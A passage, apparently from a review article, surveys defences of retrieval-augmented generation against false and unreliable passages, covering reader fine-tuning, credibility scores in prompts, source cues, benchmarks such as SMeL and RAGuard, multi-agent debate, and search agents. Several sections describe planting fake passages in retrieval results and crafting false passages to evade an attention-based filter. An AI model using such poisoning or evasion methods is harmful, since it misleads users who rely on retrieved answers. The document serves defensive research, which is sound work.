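These newer methods mostly change which documents the reader receives, so they work with closed models. Adila and colleagues also tried attention scaling in CrEst, alongside labels. Yu and colleagues' masking, described earlier, is similar to CrAM with every score set to 0 or 1.

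### Training the reader instead of filtering

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* that small models can't reliably remove bad passages, so the effort should go into teaching the model that writes the answer to cope with them.

Liu, Lin and Liu illustrate the difficulty with a short text in which Alice and Bob are running and Bob is exhausted. If the question is how Bob feels, the word "exhausted" is relevant, but a model can only tell this by connecting it with "Bob" in the text and with both "Bob" and "feel" in the question. Attention compares tokens two at a time, so a model needs several layers to combine this information. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, they argue that the model size required grows with the length of the text and soon exceeds that of a small retriever or reranker.

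They also see a problem with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the raw attention scores that the model later converts to weights. To suppress irrelevant tokens, fine-tuning has to lower their scores sharply without disturbing the balance among the relevant ones. They show that the weights stay within 5% of the ideal only if the changes to the relevant tokens' scores differ from each other by no more than about 0.05.

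To solve this, they pass each change x through a function that exaggerates small differences around zero and flattens larger ones. The function is the larger of x and ξ × tanh(x) for positive x, and the smaller of the two for negative x, where ξ is a constant. With ξ = 5, changes of −0.5 and 0.5 become about −2.3 and 2.3, so the second token's advantage grows from a factor of 2.7 to about 100. Changes of 2 and 3 become 4.8 and 5.0, so two relevant tokens keep nearly the same balance as before.

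They tested this by mixing the documents known to contain the evidence with three other retrieved documents. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy when the question came before the documents. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, it shows the share of the expected short answers that appeared in the reply.

| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ASQA |
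|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 52.1 | 61.4 | 53.7 | 42.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.7 | 72.6 | 86.1 | 95.3 | 42.3 |
| Fine-tuning with the new function | 67.6 | 74.5 | 87.1 | 97.3 | 47.2 |

Fine-tuning helped greatly, but ordinary fine-tuning supplied about 90% of the average gain, which casts doubt on the claim that it is badly suited to the task. The models also trained on thousands of questions from the same datasets as the test, and may have learned what kind of answer is usually correct in each dataset. Liu, Lin and Liu cite a finding by Ding and colleagues (2025) that specialised training of this kind helps less with newer models.

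They also found that putting the question before the documents, instead of after them, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions from 56.3% to 61.2%. This change needs no training or scores and works with closed models. A model processes text from left to right, so it can use the question to assess each document only if the question comes first.

Liu, Lin and Liu's theoretical case against filtering applies to small models. They accept that a model the size of Llama 3 8B should have enough capacity for the task, so their theory doesn't rule out using a large language model as the judge. The CrAM results also show that an imperfect filter can be very useful, since dropping passages based on GPT-3.5's ratings undid most of the damage from the fakes. Liu, Lin and Liu didn't compare their method with CrAM, saying the comparison would be unfair because CrAM involves no fine-tuning.

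The more serious problem is that they trained and tested their readers on irrelevant documents and planted no falsehoods. Their training teaches a reader to find the words that answer the question and ignore the rest, and they confirmed that it increased attention to the answer. In passage B, those words are "4 May 1913", so a reader trained this way would get better at ignoring the cattle fair and might well trust B more than before.

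Training aimed at false passages is a fairer test of their position. Jiang and colleagues included Knowledgeable-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning to rely on its memory when its documents are misleading. With one false document per question and no credibility scores, its exact-match scores were 26.8 on HotpotQA, 18.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11.2 on MuSiQue. Llama3-8B, which had no such training, did worse on all three without any defence, but scored 38.5, 23.4 and 15.3 with GLM-4-Flash's credibility scores in its prompt. The comparison is rough because the two models differ, but it suggests that giving the reader model outside information works better than training it to resist false passages.

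## Whether readers act on signs that a passage is unreliable

A separate filter would be unnecessary if readers discounted unreliable passages themselves. A reader's input often includes a passage's web address, and a developer can add warnings about bad sources or credibility scores to the prompt. Written scores were the weakest defence in the CrAM experiment. In most tests of these cues, models can usually identify the better source, but this affects their answers much less than it should.

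### When the only source is a bad one

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured how well language models ignore dubious documents. GPT-4o wrote the documents, which describe made-up government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. Since the subjects don't exist, no model could have learned the answers in training. Every document had a web address, and the prompt told the model being tested to evaluate its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

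The test has three tasks:

- **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only one document answers the question, and it comes from an untrustworthy source such as the anonymous forum 4chan. The model should reply "I don't know".
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
- **Filtering a summary.** The model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out anything that appears only in the unreliable one.

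The table shows how often each model failed when the unreliable source was 4chan and the reliable source, if there was one, was Britannica. The last four models reason at length before they answer.

| Model | 4chan only (%) | Contradiction (%) | Summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.3 | 14.7 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0 | 13.7 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3 | 19.7 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 18.3 | 45.7 |
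| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 97.3 | 7.3 | 57.0 |
| o3-mini | 98.2 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| o4-mini | 95.8 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| o3 | 99.2 | 1.3 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that often declined to answer from a dubious source, but it still failed on 37% of questions with 4chan, 47% with rambling documents of unknown origin and 71% with fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do better on all three tasks, but the figures clearly support this only for contradictions. o3 failed as often as GPT-4o with 4chan alone and about twice as often on summaries. The larger Gemma and Llama models were no better than the smaller ones at ignoring 4chan and were worse at summaries.

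The wording of the prompt may explain some of the near-total failure on the first task. The prompt's instruction was to discard "less trustworthy" sources, but when only one source answers the question, there is no other to compare it with. A question supplied with a page about an agency could also reasonably be read as a request for the figure on that page. The much lower error rates for contradictions show that source quality does affect the answer when a better source is available. But a search on an obscure subject like the Vellmoor Bridge may well return only the bad passage.

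### Repetition can outweigh a better source

Choosing between Britannica and 4chan is easy. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured how strongly more ordinary sources influence 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They made pairs of fact tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and both values were equally plausible. They recorded the probability of each answer without sources, then again after attributing one table to, say, an invented government agency and the other to an invented social media user. If the probability of the agency's answer rises from 50% to 60%, the preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

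Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, and most rankings put government first. All 13 favoured a table with a named source over one without. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. An academic title made little difference.

But when two social media users gave the same answer in separate tables, every model switched from the government's answer to theirs, with an average shift of 34 points. The models were responding mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it, which could have been a sensible reason to switch. The shift was 30 points when one user's table appeared twice, but only 6 points when a single table named both users.

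Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess each source's credibility and added that repetition "should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better: they trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without one. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect from 33 points to 7 in conflicts between government and social media sources. Deleting the duplicate would also have worked, as they acknowledge, but real search results often contain reworded copies that are harder to find.

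The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so these results may not hold for a reasoning model like o3. For simpler readers, they suggest that two copies of passage B could outweigh one copy of passage A, even if the prompt names a much better source for A.

### From judging a source to using the judgement

Models often contradict their own assessments of sources. While preparing one SMeL summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and needs caution, but it still included the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program" in the summary as a possible real programme. Schuster and colleagues also asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one type of source but favoured the other when choosing between conflicting facts.

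A model may give a bad source too much weight because it misjudges the source or because its judgement doesn't affect its answer. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then asked again after telling them that a named news site had given a certain figure. The sites came from a set of 132 with published reliability ratings.

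When the same claim came from two different sites, the more reliable site had the larger effect on the model's answer in 51% to 52% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Newer and larger models did no better on this measure, but they more often kept answers that were already right. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when it received a false figure, against 58% for GPT-3.5. So a newer reader may resist passage B if it knows the bridge opened in 1931, but if it doesn't, naming a disreputable source does little to stop it from accepting the passage's date.

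In another version, the models had to rate the site's reliability before answering again. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the size of the change in their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. The models therefore lost information both when judging the site and when acting on that judgment. The 0.46 may overstate how much they acted on their judgment of the site, because a low rating could partly reflect disbelief in the claim itself. Rating the site first raised the correlation between the change in answers and published reliability only from about 0.03 to 0.09.

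A passage can also contain evidence that it is unreliable. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure such as customer retention. One source disagreed with the others and supported its estimate with an impossible statistic. For example, it gave a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400, when the true width would be about 3.5 to 4 points.

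Opus 4.5 spotted this flaw every time when it reviewed the claim alone. In the chat, it questioned the interval in its reasoning only 15% of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases it still endorsed the source. Pradhan and Goley scored each estimate from 0 (matching the other sources) to 1 (matching the dissenting source). Opus 4.5 averaged 0.67 when the dissenting source's statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid.

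Pradhan and Goley found a possible explanation in the hidden states of two open models. They could tell from these states whether a claim's statistics were valid when the claim stood alone, but did little better than chance when it appeared among other sources. Even then, they could still tell whether the description of the method sounded professional. So when a prompt contains other sources, the models may often fail to detect that a number is impossible, whereas Gemini detected the problem but ignored it.

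This is a good argument for a separate filter, because a judge that reads one passage at a time could catch errors that the same model misses when it combines several. But someone would have to calibrate the judge first, because all six models also criticised every valid claim when asked to review it.

### Mentioning a contradiction without resolving it

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reader that says its sources disagree is safer than one that doesn't, using conversations with four questions each. In one, a user asks about the benefits of vitamin D, whether high doses are safe, why the sources disagree, and finally how much to take. The system retrieves five documents for each question and keeps earlier ones in the prompt. Yu and colleagues added misleading sentences to 30% of the documents, such as a claim that the World Health Organization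 had confirmed complete safety.

They counted how often the reader acknowledged a contradiction at the third question and used a small language model to judge whether the final recommendation was dangerous. Two people also labelled 50 conversations per reader.

| Reader | Acknowledged a contradiction (%) | Dangerous, model judge (%) | Dangerous, human labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44 | 55 | 18 |
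| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 67 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 39 | 11 |

Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions most often and, according to the model judge, gave the most dangerous advice. Mistral-7B was lowest on both measures. Within each reader's conversations, dangerous recommendations were not clearly more or less likely when the reader acknowledged a contradiction.

These measurements are rough. Yu and colleagues detected acknowledgement by searching for keywords, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the matches. The model judge agreed with people only slightly more than chance would predict. In a sample of 194 replies, it rated 41% as dangerous while people rated 13% as dangerous, partly because it penalised replies that only discussed a risk.

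The human labels don't resolve the question either, because the published figures are inconsistent. Mistral-7B acknowledged a contradiction in 8% of 50 conversations, which is four, yet the paper reports that 6.3% of those four ended dangerously, which is less than one conversation. The figures behind the finding that larger models are worse are also inconsistent. As Qwen2.5 grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of advice that model judges called dangerous rose from 55% to 94%. The human figures for the four sizes rose much less, at 18%, 15%, 22% and 24%. For the largest model, 24% of 25 replies is six, but another column gives ten dangerous replies among those that acknowledged a contradiction. The results support only the modest conclusion that saying "the sources disagree" is not good evidence that a small model's advice is safe.

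Yu and colleagues also report that filtering brought little benefit when the user asked only one question. With 30% of documents altered, the judge rated 14.7% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's replies dangerous without a filter and 15.0% with a filter based on source. Perfect filtering, which removed every altered document, lowered the figure only to 10.3%. With 10% altered, perfect filtering appeared to raise it from 9.3% to 14.3%, presumably through noise. Since even perfect filtering hardly helped, this experiment can't show much about imperfect filters.

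In the longer conversations, a policy that used perfect labels to remove altered documents cut the rate at which the judge recorded danger from 67% to 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 39% to 28% for Llama-3-8B. Much of the recorded danger therefore had some other cause, such as earlier replies in the conversation, the model's own poor advice or the judge's mistakes. Every conversation included misleading documents at some stage, so there is no run without them to use as a baseline for measuring their harm.

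### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell the reader to be careful. When Yu and colleagues warned that documents might contain errors, the share of dangerous recommendations fell from 67% to 57% for Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 39% to 52% for Llama-3-8B. Telling the models instead to express uncertainty when evidence conflicted cut Qwen2.5-7B's share to 35% but raised Llama-3-8B's to 47%. By human labels, the share under this second instruction also fell for Qwen2.5-7B, from 15% to 8%, and rose for Llama-3-8B, from 11% to 13%, but each condition had only 25 replies, so these changes amount to one or two replies.

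Warnings can also make a reader doubt good evidence. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, a general instruction to think critically did little. A checklist that named the exact statistical errors lowered Opus 4.5's score from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible, but also from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley call the effect of such prompts blanket scepticism. That description seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose score fell from 0.48 to 0.26 with impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 with valid ones. Still, a developer will rarely know in advance which errors to name.

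### Newer models

Developers have replaced most of the models in the SMeL Test, but newer models also often adopt answers from an unreliable source. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports a 90-question test of Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models (Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5) with an unreliable search tool. When the tool returned its target answer, the models adopted it 49% to 59% of the time. They still did so 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without the tool.

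In *DRNOISE* (2026), adding one misleading document to a research task cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 82% to 16%, even though its searches found the true information in every task. GPT-5.4 also ran fewer searches, 4.5 per task instead of 7.1. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), research agents could adopt false conclusions from material that models had consistently classified as misleading, a gap like the one in the SMeL Test.

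None of these experiments included the strongest models of December 2026, so the best current readers may handle bad sources well.

### A score in the prompt or a score applied by the program

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, come closest to testing a credibility score written as text. They gave two small models four-option questions with a hint from a predictor, and stated how often the predictor was right. By Li and Yu's rule for weighting sources, a hint from a predictor with accuracy r should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

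3r / (1 − r)

The factor is 57 at 95%, 1 at 25% (pure guessing) and 0.16 at 5%.

Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore multiply the odds by 361. On average, it multiplied them by about 4 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right.

Suppose passage A says 1931 and has a score of 0.95, passage B says 1913 and has a score of 0.05, and the reader would otherwise find the two years equally likely. If the scores in the prompt worked as they did in this experiment, Gemma would give 1931 a probability of about 60% and Qwen about 81%. A reader that used the scores correctly would give it over 99%. If the program deletes B instead, no passage supports 1913 and the reader doesn't have to interpret a score.

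Telling both models that the answer was *not* a particular option moved them away from it, and worked better than giving a low number. A note such as "the bridge did not open in 1913" might protect a reader better than "credibility: 0.05", though it would do more harm if the judge was wrong. General statements of distrust were less effective. Hints from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still pulled both models slightly towards the suggested answer. When Guo and colleagues put hints inside a mock retrieved passage, an explicit warning weakened their effect but didn't remove it.

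Training may be why models follow unreliable sources. Guo and colleagues built a small artificial model with one informative source of hints and one useless source. When they rewarded it for following either, it began to follow the useless source too. They couldn't check whether the same thing had happened in the real models because they had no access to those models' training. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest another cause: models learn from text without source labels, so they have to pick up differences between sources from style.

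Models differ in how they respond to stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a test in which every hint was wrong. When the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the rate of following the hint rose from 1% to 59% for Gemma and from 3% to 20% for Claude, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B changed little. Following a source described as 90% reliable isn't necessarily a mistake. But because the same score can affect one model much more than another, developers who write scores into prompts would have to test them again whenever they changed the model.

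If the program applies a cut-off, it removes the same passages for every reader and can delete exact duplicates at the same time. But it also applies the judge's mistakes to every reader, whereas a reader that is shown labels and gives them little weight may avoid those mistakes.

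## Tests with real misinformation and conflicting evidence

Most published results on filtering come from tests built the same way. Researchers take a question with a known answer, have a language model write a passage that supports one wrong answer, and mix it with genuine text, usually from Wikipedia. These tests are easy to score because the researchers know which passage is false and what the right answer is.

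Planting false passages in a test also makes them easier to filter out. A planted passage usually states one falsehood outright and often has its own style, as in MacNoise. Some of the fakes in the CrAM tests even named the right answer. The researchers also decide how many false passages to plant, so they can tune a method to that number.

Ordinary documents can mislead a reader without anyone having altered them:

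- Selective framing: a leaflet says that the Vellmoor Bridge has closed four times this year, but not that each closure lasted an hour.
- Outdated facts: a page gives a toll that the council has since abolished.
- Ambiguity: the question asks about "the bridge at Vellmoor", and the town also has a railway bridge, which opened in 1887.
- Honest disagreement: one engineer expects the bridge to last another 20 years and another expects 40.

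A detector trained on tampered passages would have no tampering to find in any of these. The ambiguous question and the engineers' estimates also have no single right answer to score against.

### Political claims and Reddit posts

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, object that synthetic falsehoods are often crude, such as a film's box-office total with the number changed. They built a dataset called RAGuard from text that people had written for their own reasons:

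1. They collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, about half of them true.
2. For each claim, they searched Google for related Reddit posts, which gave them 16,331 posts in total.
3. GPT-4 read each post and said whether, based on that post, it agreed with the claim. They labelled the post "supporting" if this led GPT-4 to the right verdict (2,685 posts), "misleading" if it led to the wrong one (1,812) and "unrelated" if GPT-4 found no evidence either way (11,834).

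A post therefore counts as "misleading" if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict, even if the post says nothing false. Repeating the exercise on a sample with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly produced the same labels.

Eight models then judged the claims true or false after being warned that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. The table shows their accuracy. Guessing would score about 50%.

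| Model | No posts | Top post retrieved | Top five retrieved | Posts found for the claim | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 53.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 51.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 52.6 | 36.0 |
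| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 50.1 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 51.9 | 33.4 |

Every model did best with no posts. With ordinary retrieval, though, the average loss was only 3.4 points with one post and 4.6 with five, and o4-mini's losses of under a point could be due to chance.

Average accuracy fell from 65.0% to 36.5% with the misleading posts, but that comparison exaggerates their effect. GPT-4 had already reached the wrong verdict when given each of these posts, and it might have been wrong about some of the claims without them. Hard claims will therefore have more posts labelled misleading, while the 65.0% is an average over all claims.

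Unrelated posts may do more harm in total than misleading ones. When the models read the posts found for each claim, average accuracy fell by 11.7 points. If one in nine of those posts was misleading, as in the whole collection, misleading posts would account for only about three of those points. Supporting posts should raise accuracy, so most of the loss probably came from unrelated ones. Perhaps the models tended to answer "false" whenever a post didn't confirm the claim.

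Even a perfect credibility score might miss many of the misleading posts, because such posts can cause errors without being false, like passage C in the bridge example. In one case, a model accepted a claim about a tax rise because a user had asked, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?" Another model used a post about a cost of $300 million to support a figure of $300 billion. A third rejected a claim about job growth in the 2000s because of accurate figures for 2024. A score for passage utility would suit such posts better, as would a check that the post and the claim refer to the same period and quantity.

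Zeng and colleagues tried only one defence, Corrective RAG, which scores relevance and searches the web when the scores are low. Llama 2 was right on 50.6% of claims when it read no posts and 37.2% with Corrective RAG, which added web results in 70.1% of cases. Because Corrective RAG scores relevance, this result is weak evidence about filtering by credibility. The comparison also lacks a score for Llama 2 reading the same posts without Corrective RAG, so the posts themselves could have caused the drop. Replies other than "true" or "false" counted as wrong, which might help explain a score so far below 50%.

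Zeng and colleagues also asked four people to judge 64 claims, first without a post and then with one. There were 36 supporting posts, 20 misleading ones and 8 unrelated ones. The two people with little political knowledge became more accurate after seeing the posts and the two experts stayed about as accurate, while the models got worse. This suggests that people can discount posts that mislead models, but the study is tiny. The people could also keep their first answers, whereas the models judged each claim afresh.

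### Questions with several right answers

Suppose someone asks when Michael Jordan was born. The search returns three pages about the basketball player (1963), one about the Berkeley professor of the same name (1956) and one page altered to show 1998. A good answer gives 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor.

A filter that rewards agreement would work poorly here. MIRAGE's formula adds log 3, or 1.10, to the score of each of the three claims for 1963, because each has two supporters. It adds nothing for the claims for 1956 and 1998, which have no supporters. Unless source or relevance ratings separate those two, a cut-off strict enough to delete the false year also deletes the professor's.

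*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 questions. Each question has one to three valid answers, and each answer has one to three documents supporting it. Each question also comes with up to two documents in which a wrong answer has replaced a valid one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. A reply counts as correct only if it gives every valid answer and no false one.

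Their method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the reader instead of scoring the documents. Each copy answers from its document alone. Another model, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The copies read this and can defend or revise their own answers, for up to three rounds. A question with the average of 5.5 documents can take about 20 model calls.

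The table compares MADAM-RAG with two other methods. One puts every document in a single prompt. The other, Astute RAG, sorts the documents and the model's own knowledge into consistent groups and answers from the most reliable group. FaithEval tests how methods handle misinformation, AmbigDocs tests how they handle ambiguity, and RAMDocs combines both with noise.

| Reader and questions | No documents | One prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
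|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, FaithEval | 26.7 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AmbigDocs | 4.3 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, RAMDocs | 5.8 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, FaithEval | 26.4 | 38.5 | 44.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, AmbigDocs | 1.8 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, RAMDocs | 4.2 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FaithEval | 31.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
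| GPT-4o-mini, AmbigDocs | 1.0 | 51.5 | 15.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RAMDocs | 2.5 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG chooses one consistent group of documents, which can hurt its results. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the FaithEval score by 13 points but cut the AmbigDocs score from 51.5 to 15.0. The AmbigDocs drop was much smaller with the other two reader models.

MADAM-RAG scored highest in every row. It beat the single prompt by 16 to 19 points on FaithEval but by only 2 to 6 on RAMDocs, which combines the problems. Llama's 1.8-point gain on RAMDocs amounts to nine questions out of 500. The debate contributed less than the aggregator. On FaithEval, Llama's score rose from 37.8 after one round to 43.1 after three, while removing the aggregator lowered it by 19 points.

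Wang and colleagues then took 200 questions with two valid answers, each supported by one document, and added one to three documents that promoted the same kind of false alternative. With three added, the single prompt and Astute RAG had each lost 46 points. MADAM-RAG also declined but stayed ahead of both. RAMDocs adds realistic ambiguity, but its false documents are all still synthetic, made by swapping entities.

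### Opponents who adapt

A test that uses only passages written before the filter existed can't show how well the filter detects falsehoods rewritten to get past it.

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, tested their own filter both ways. They reasoned that a single passage can override nine others only if it gets an unusual amount of the reader's attention. The filter adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to each passage and converts the totals to shares. If the shares vary too much, it removes the passage with the largest share and checks again, up to a set number of removals.

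The table shows results on RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, with ten passages from Google. In the last four columns, one of the ten is a false passage written by a language model. GPT-4o's attention isn't accessible, so the program measured Mistral 7B's instead.

| Reader | Clean, no filter | Clean, filter | One false, no filter | One false, filter | False answers, no filter | False answers, filter |
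|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72.0 | 64.0 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.0 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 17.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0 | 67.0 | 21.0 | 57.4 | 29.4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 56.0 | 57.0 | 46.3 | 53.0 | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 63.0 | 55.6 | 61.4 | 26.6 | 9.2 |

The filter cut false answers by half or more for every reader. But it lowered accuracy on clean passages by 4 to 8 points for four of the five readers, even though its settings let it remove at most one passage. Presumably the passage with the most attention often contained the answer. Like other measures of a passage's influence on the answer, attention doesn't show whether the passage makes the answer right or wrong.

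Choudhary and colleagues then created false passages designed to avoid the filter. These produced the false answer up to 35% of the time, though the test used only 20 questions per dataset. Ordinary RAG still did worse against these passages. Choudhary and colleagues treat 35% as an extreme case because making the passages took about a thousand times as much computing time as the earlier attacks and required full access to the model and to the other passages. But a method that needs less computing could make such results less exceptional, and Wan and colleagues' editing of false evidence needed only a few rounds of feedback from a language model.

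The filter also has limits that tuning would not remove, because it relies on most passages being genuine and at least two of them supporting the right answer. Choudhary and colleagues note that if one passage gives 1931 and another gives 1913, no defence of this kind can determine which is right without outside evidence.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, criticises this filter and three others for assuming that a system can detect and remove planted passages before they affect the answer. It calls that assumption fragile against opponents who adapt. Choudhary and colleagues' results support a milder version of this criticism, since their filter became much less effective but still helped.

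### Search and research agents

A search agent chooses its own queries and reads live web pages, so nobody can vet them beforehand. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sampled 8,933 top-ranked search results and found that 4.3% came from content farms or similar sites. That is far below the quarter or half that many filtering tests plant, although a low-quality page isn't necessarily false. On 1,000 health questions, turning search on changed an agent's yes-or-no answer 46 times, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

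The main test added one fake page to real Google results in each of 300 scenarios, which covered five types of risk, including misinformation, hidden advertising and malicious instructions. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer 90.5% of the time when it had to rely on a single search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 4.6% of the time when it could choose its own searches. Misinformation was the hardest type of risk for the models to resist.

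Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini as a filter that removed unreliable pages before the agent read them. It caught 44.2% of the fake pages and cut unsafe answers by about half in two agents, while a written reminder to be careful had little effect. Most of the pages it caught were not very stealthy, and GPT-4.1-mini had written them itself. The 44.2% figure also does not measure how many genuine pages the filter removed.

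Searching more can help about as much as this filter did. An agent using GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers 74% of the time with no minimum number of searches, and 37% when it had to run nine. The fake page appeared only in the first search, so later searches diluted it with other results.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* added false documents to the search results of agents that write long reports. A single false document raised the share of reports endorsing its conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Yet the three models running the open-source agents had each classified all of these documents as misleading when asked to check them using a web search.

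The test can't show how well those checks would work as a filter, because the researchers kept only documents that five models had all flagged. It does show that a filter would matter most just before the final synthesis. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 85.5% of reports when the documents arrived at that point, compared with 40.5% when they arrived before the research began. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested defences that told one agent to verify its evidence or had a second agent check the finished report. These lowered the adoption rate from 60–76% to between 15% and 62%, depending on the model and the defence.

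*DRNOISE* is a harder case for any filter that reads one document at a time. No single document contains the true answer, so the agent has to work it out from records such as delivery logs and certificates. The false document is a plausible summary of the same business. A judge reading it alone would have little to check it against, and even if it were deleted, the agent would still have to work out the answer from the records. One false summary cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 96.3% to 26.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 88.7% to 1.0%.

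GPT-5.4 got 12 of 100 answers right at first, 28 when told to verify its evidence, and 67 when told specifically to check summaries against records. When it received the false summary and all the records together, and so didn't have to search, it got 91 right. Many of its errors therefore came from stopping its search too early, which a credibility score alone would not fix.

Newer models vary widely in how often they repeat misinformation. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) measured how often models recommended something that didn't exist after a simulated social network had spread posts about it. Claude Opus 5 did so 15.3% of the time, GPT-5.5 35.5% and Qwen3-32B 75.8%. Searching again lowered these rates by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

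Some current systems filter results for qualities other than accuracy. In *QREF* (2026), a search agent, a model is prompted to keep results that advance the agent's reasoning and discard redundant ones, but not to check whether they are true. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that filters by source, using published trust scores for websites. Any site missing from the list gets a score of 0.0, so the Vellmoor bridge authority might rank with the least trusted sites.

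*LiveFact* (2026) examines frontier models' verdicts on fake news claims that the supplied evidence contradicts. The models missed 16.55% of these claims through caution, for instance by calling them ambiguous, and only 0.22% through hallucination. A program that filters on such verdicts must either delete the passages judged ambiguous, some of which are true, or keep them and let some false ones through.

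In everyday use, missing sources may matter more than false ones. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news. Four of them scored above 90%. Over 70% of errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong source or nothing relevant. Removing passages can't supply a source the search missed. BBC articles are easy to find, so the share could differ for subjects where poor sources dominate.

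### The main methods side by side

Each row below gives one comparison, and scores are comparable only within a row. Arrows point from the score without the method to the score with it. A dash marks a missing score.

Only the trained detector and MIRAGE have a full set of scores on the same questions. Corrective RAG is the only method in the table tested on misleading text that people wrote for their own reasons.

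| Method | Falsehoods tested | Reader | No passages | Clean passages | With falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' trained detector | Machine rewrites, 35% of documents | GPT-3.5 | 32.0 | 50.4 → 51.2 | 16.0 → 21.5 |
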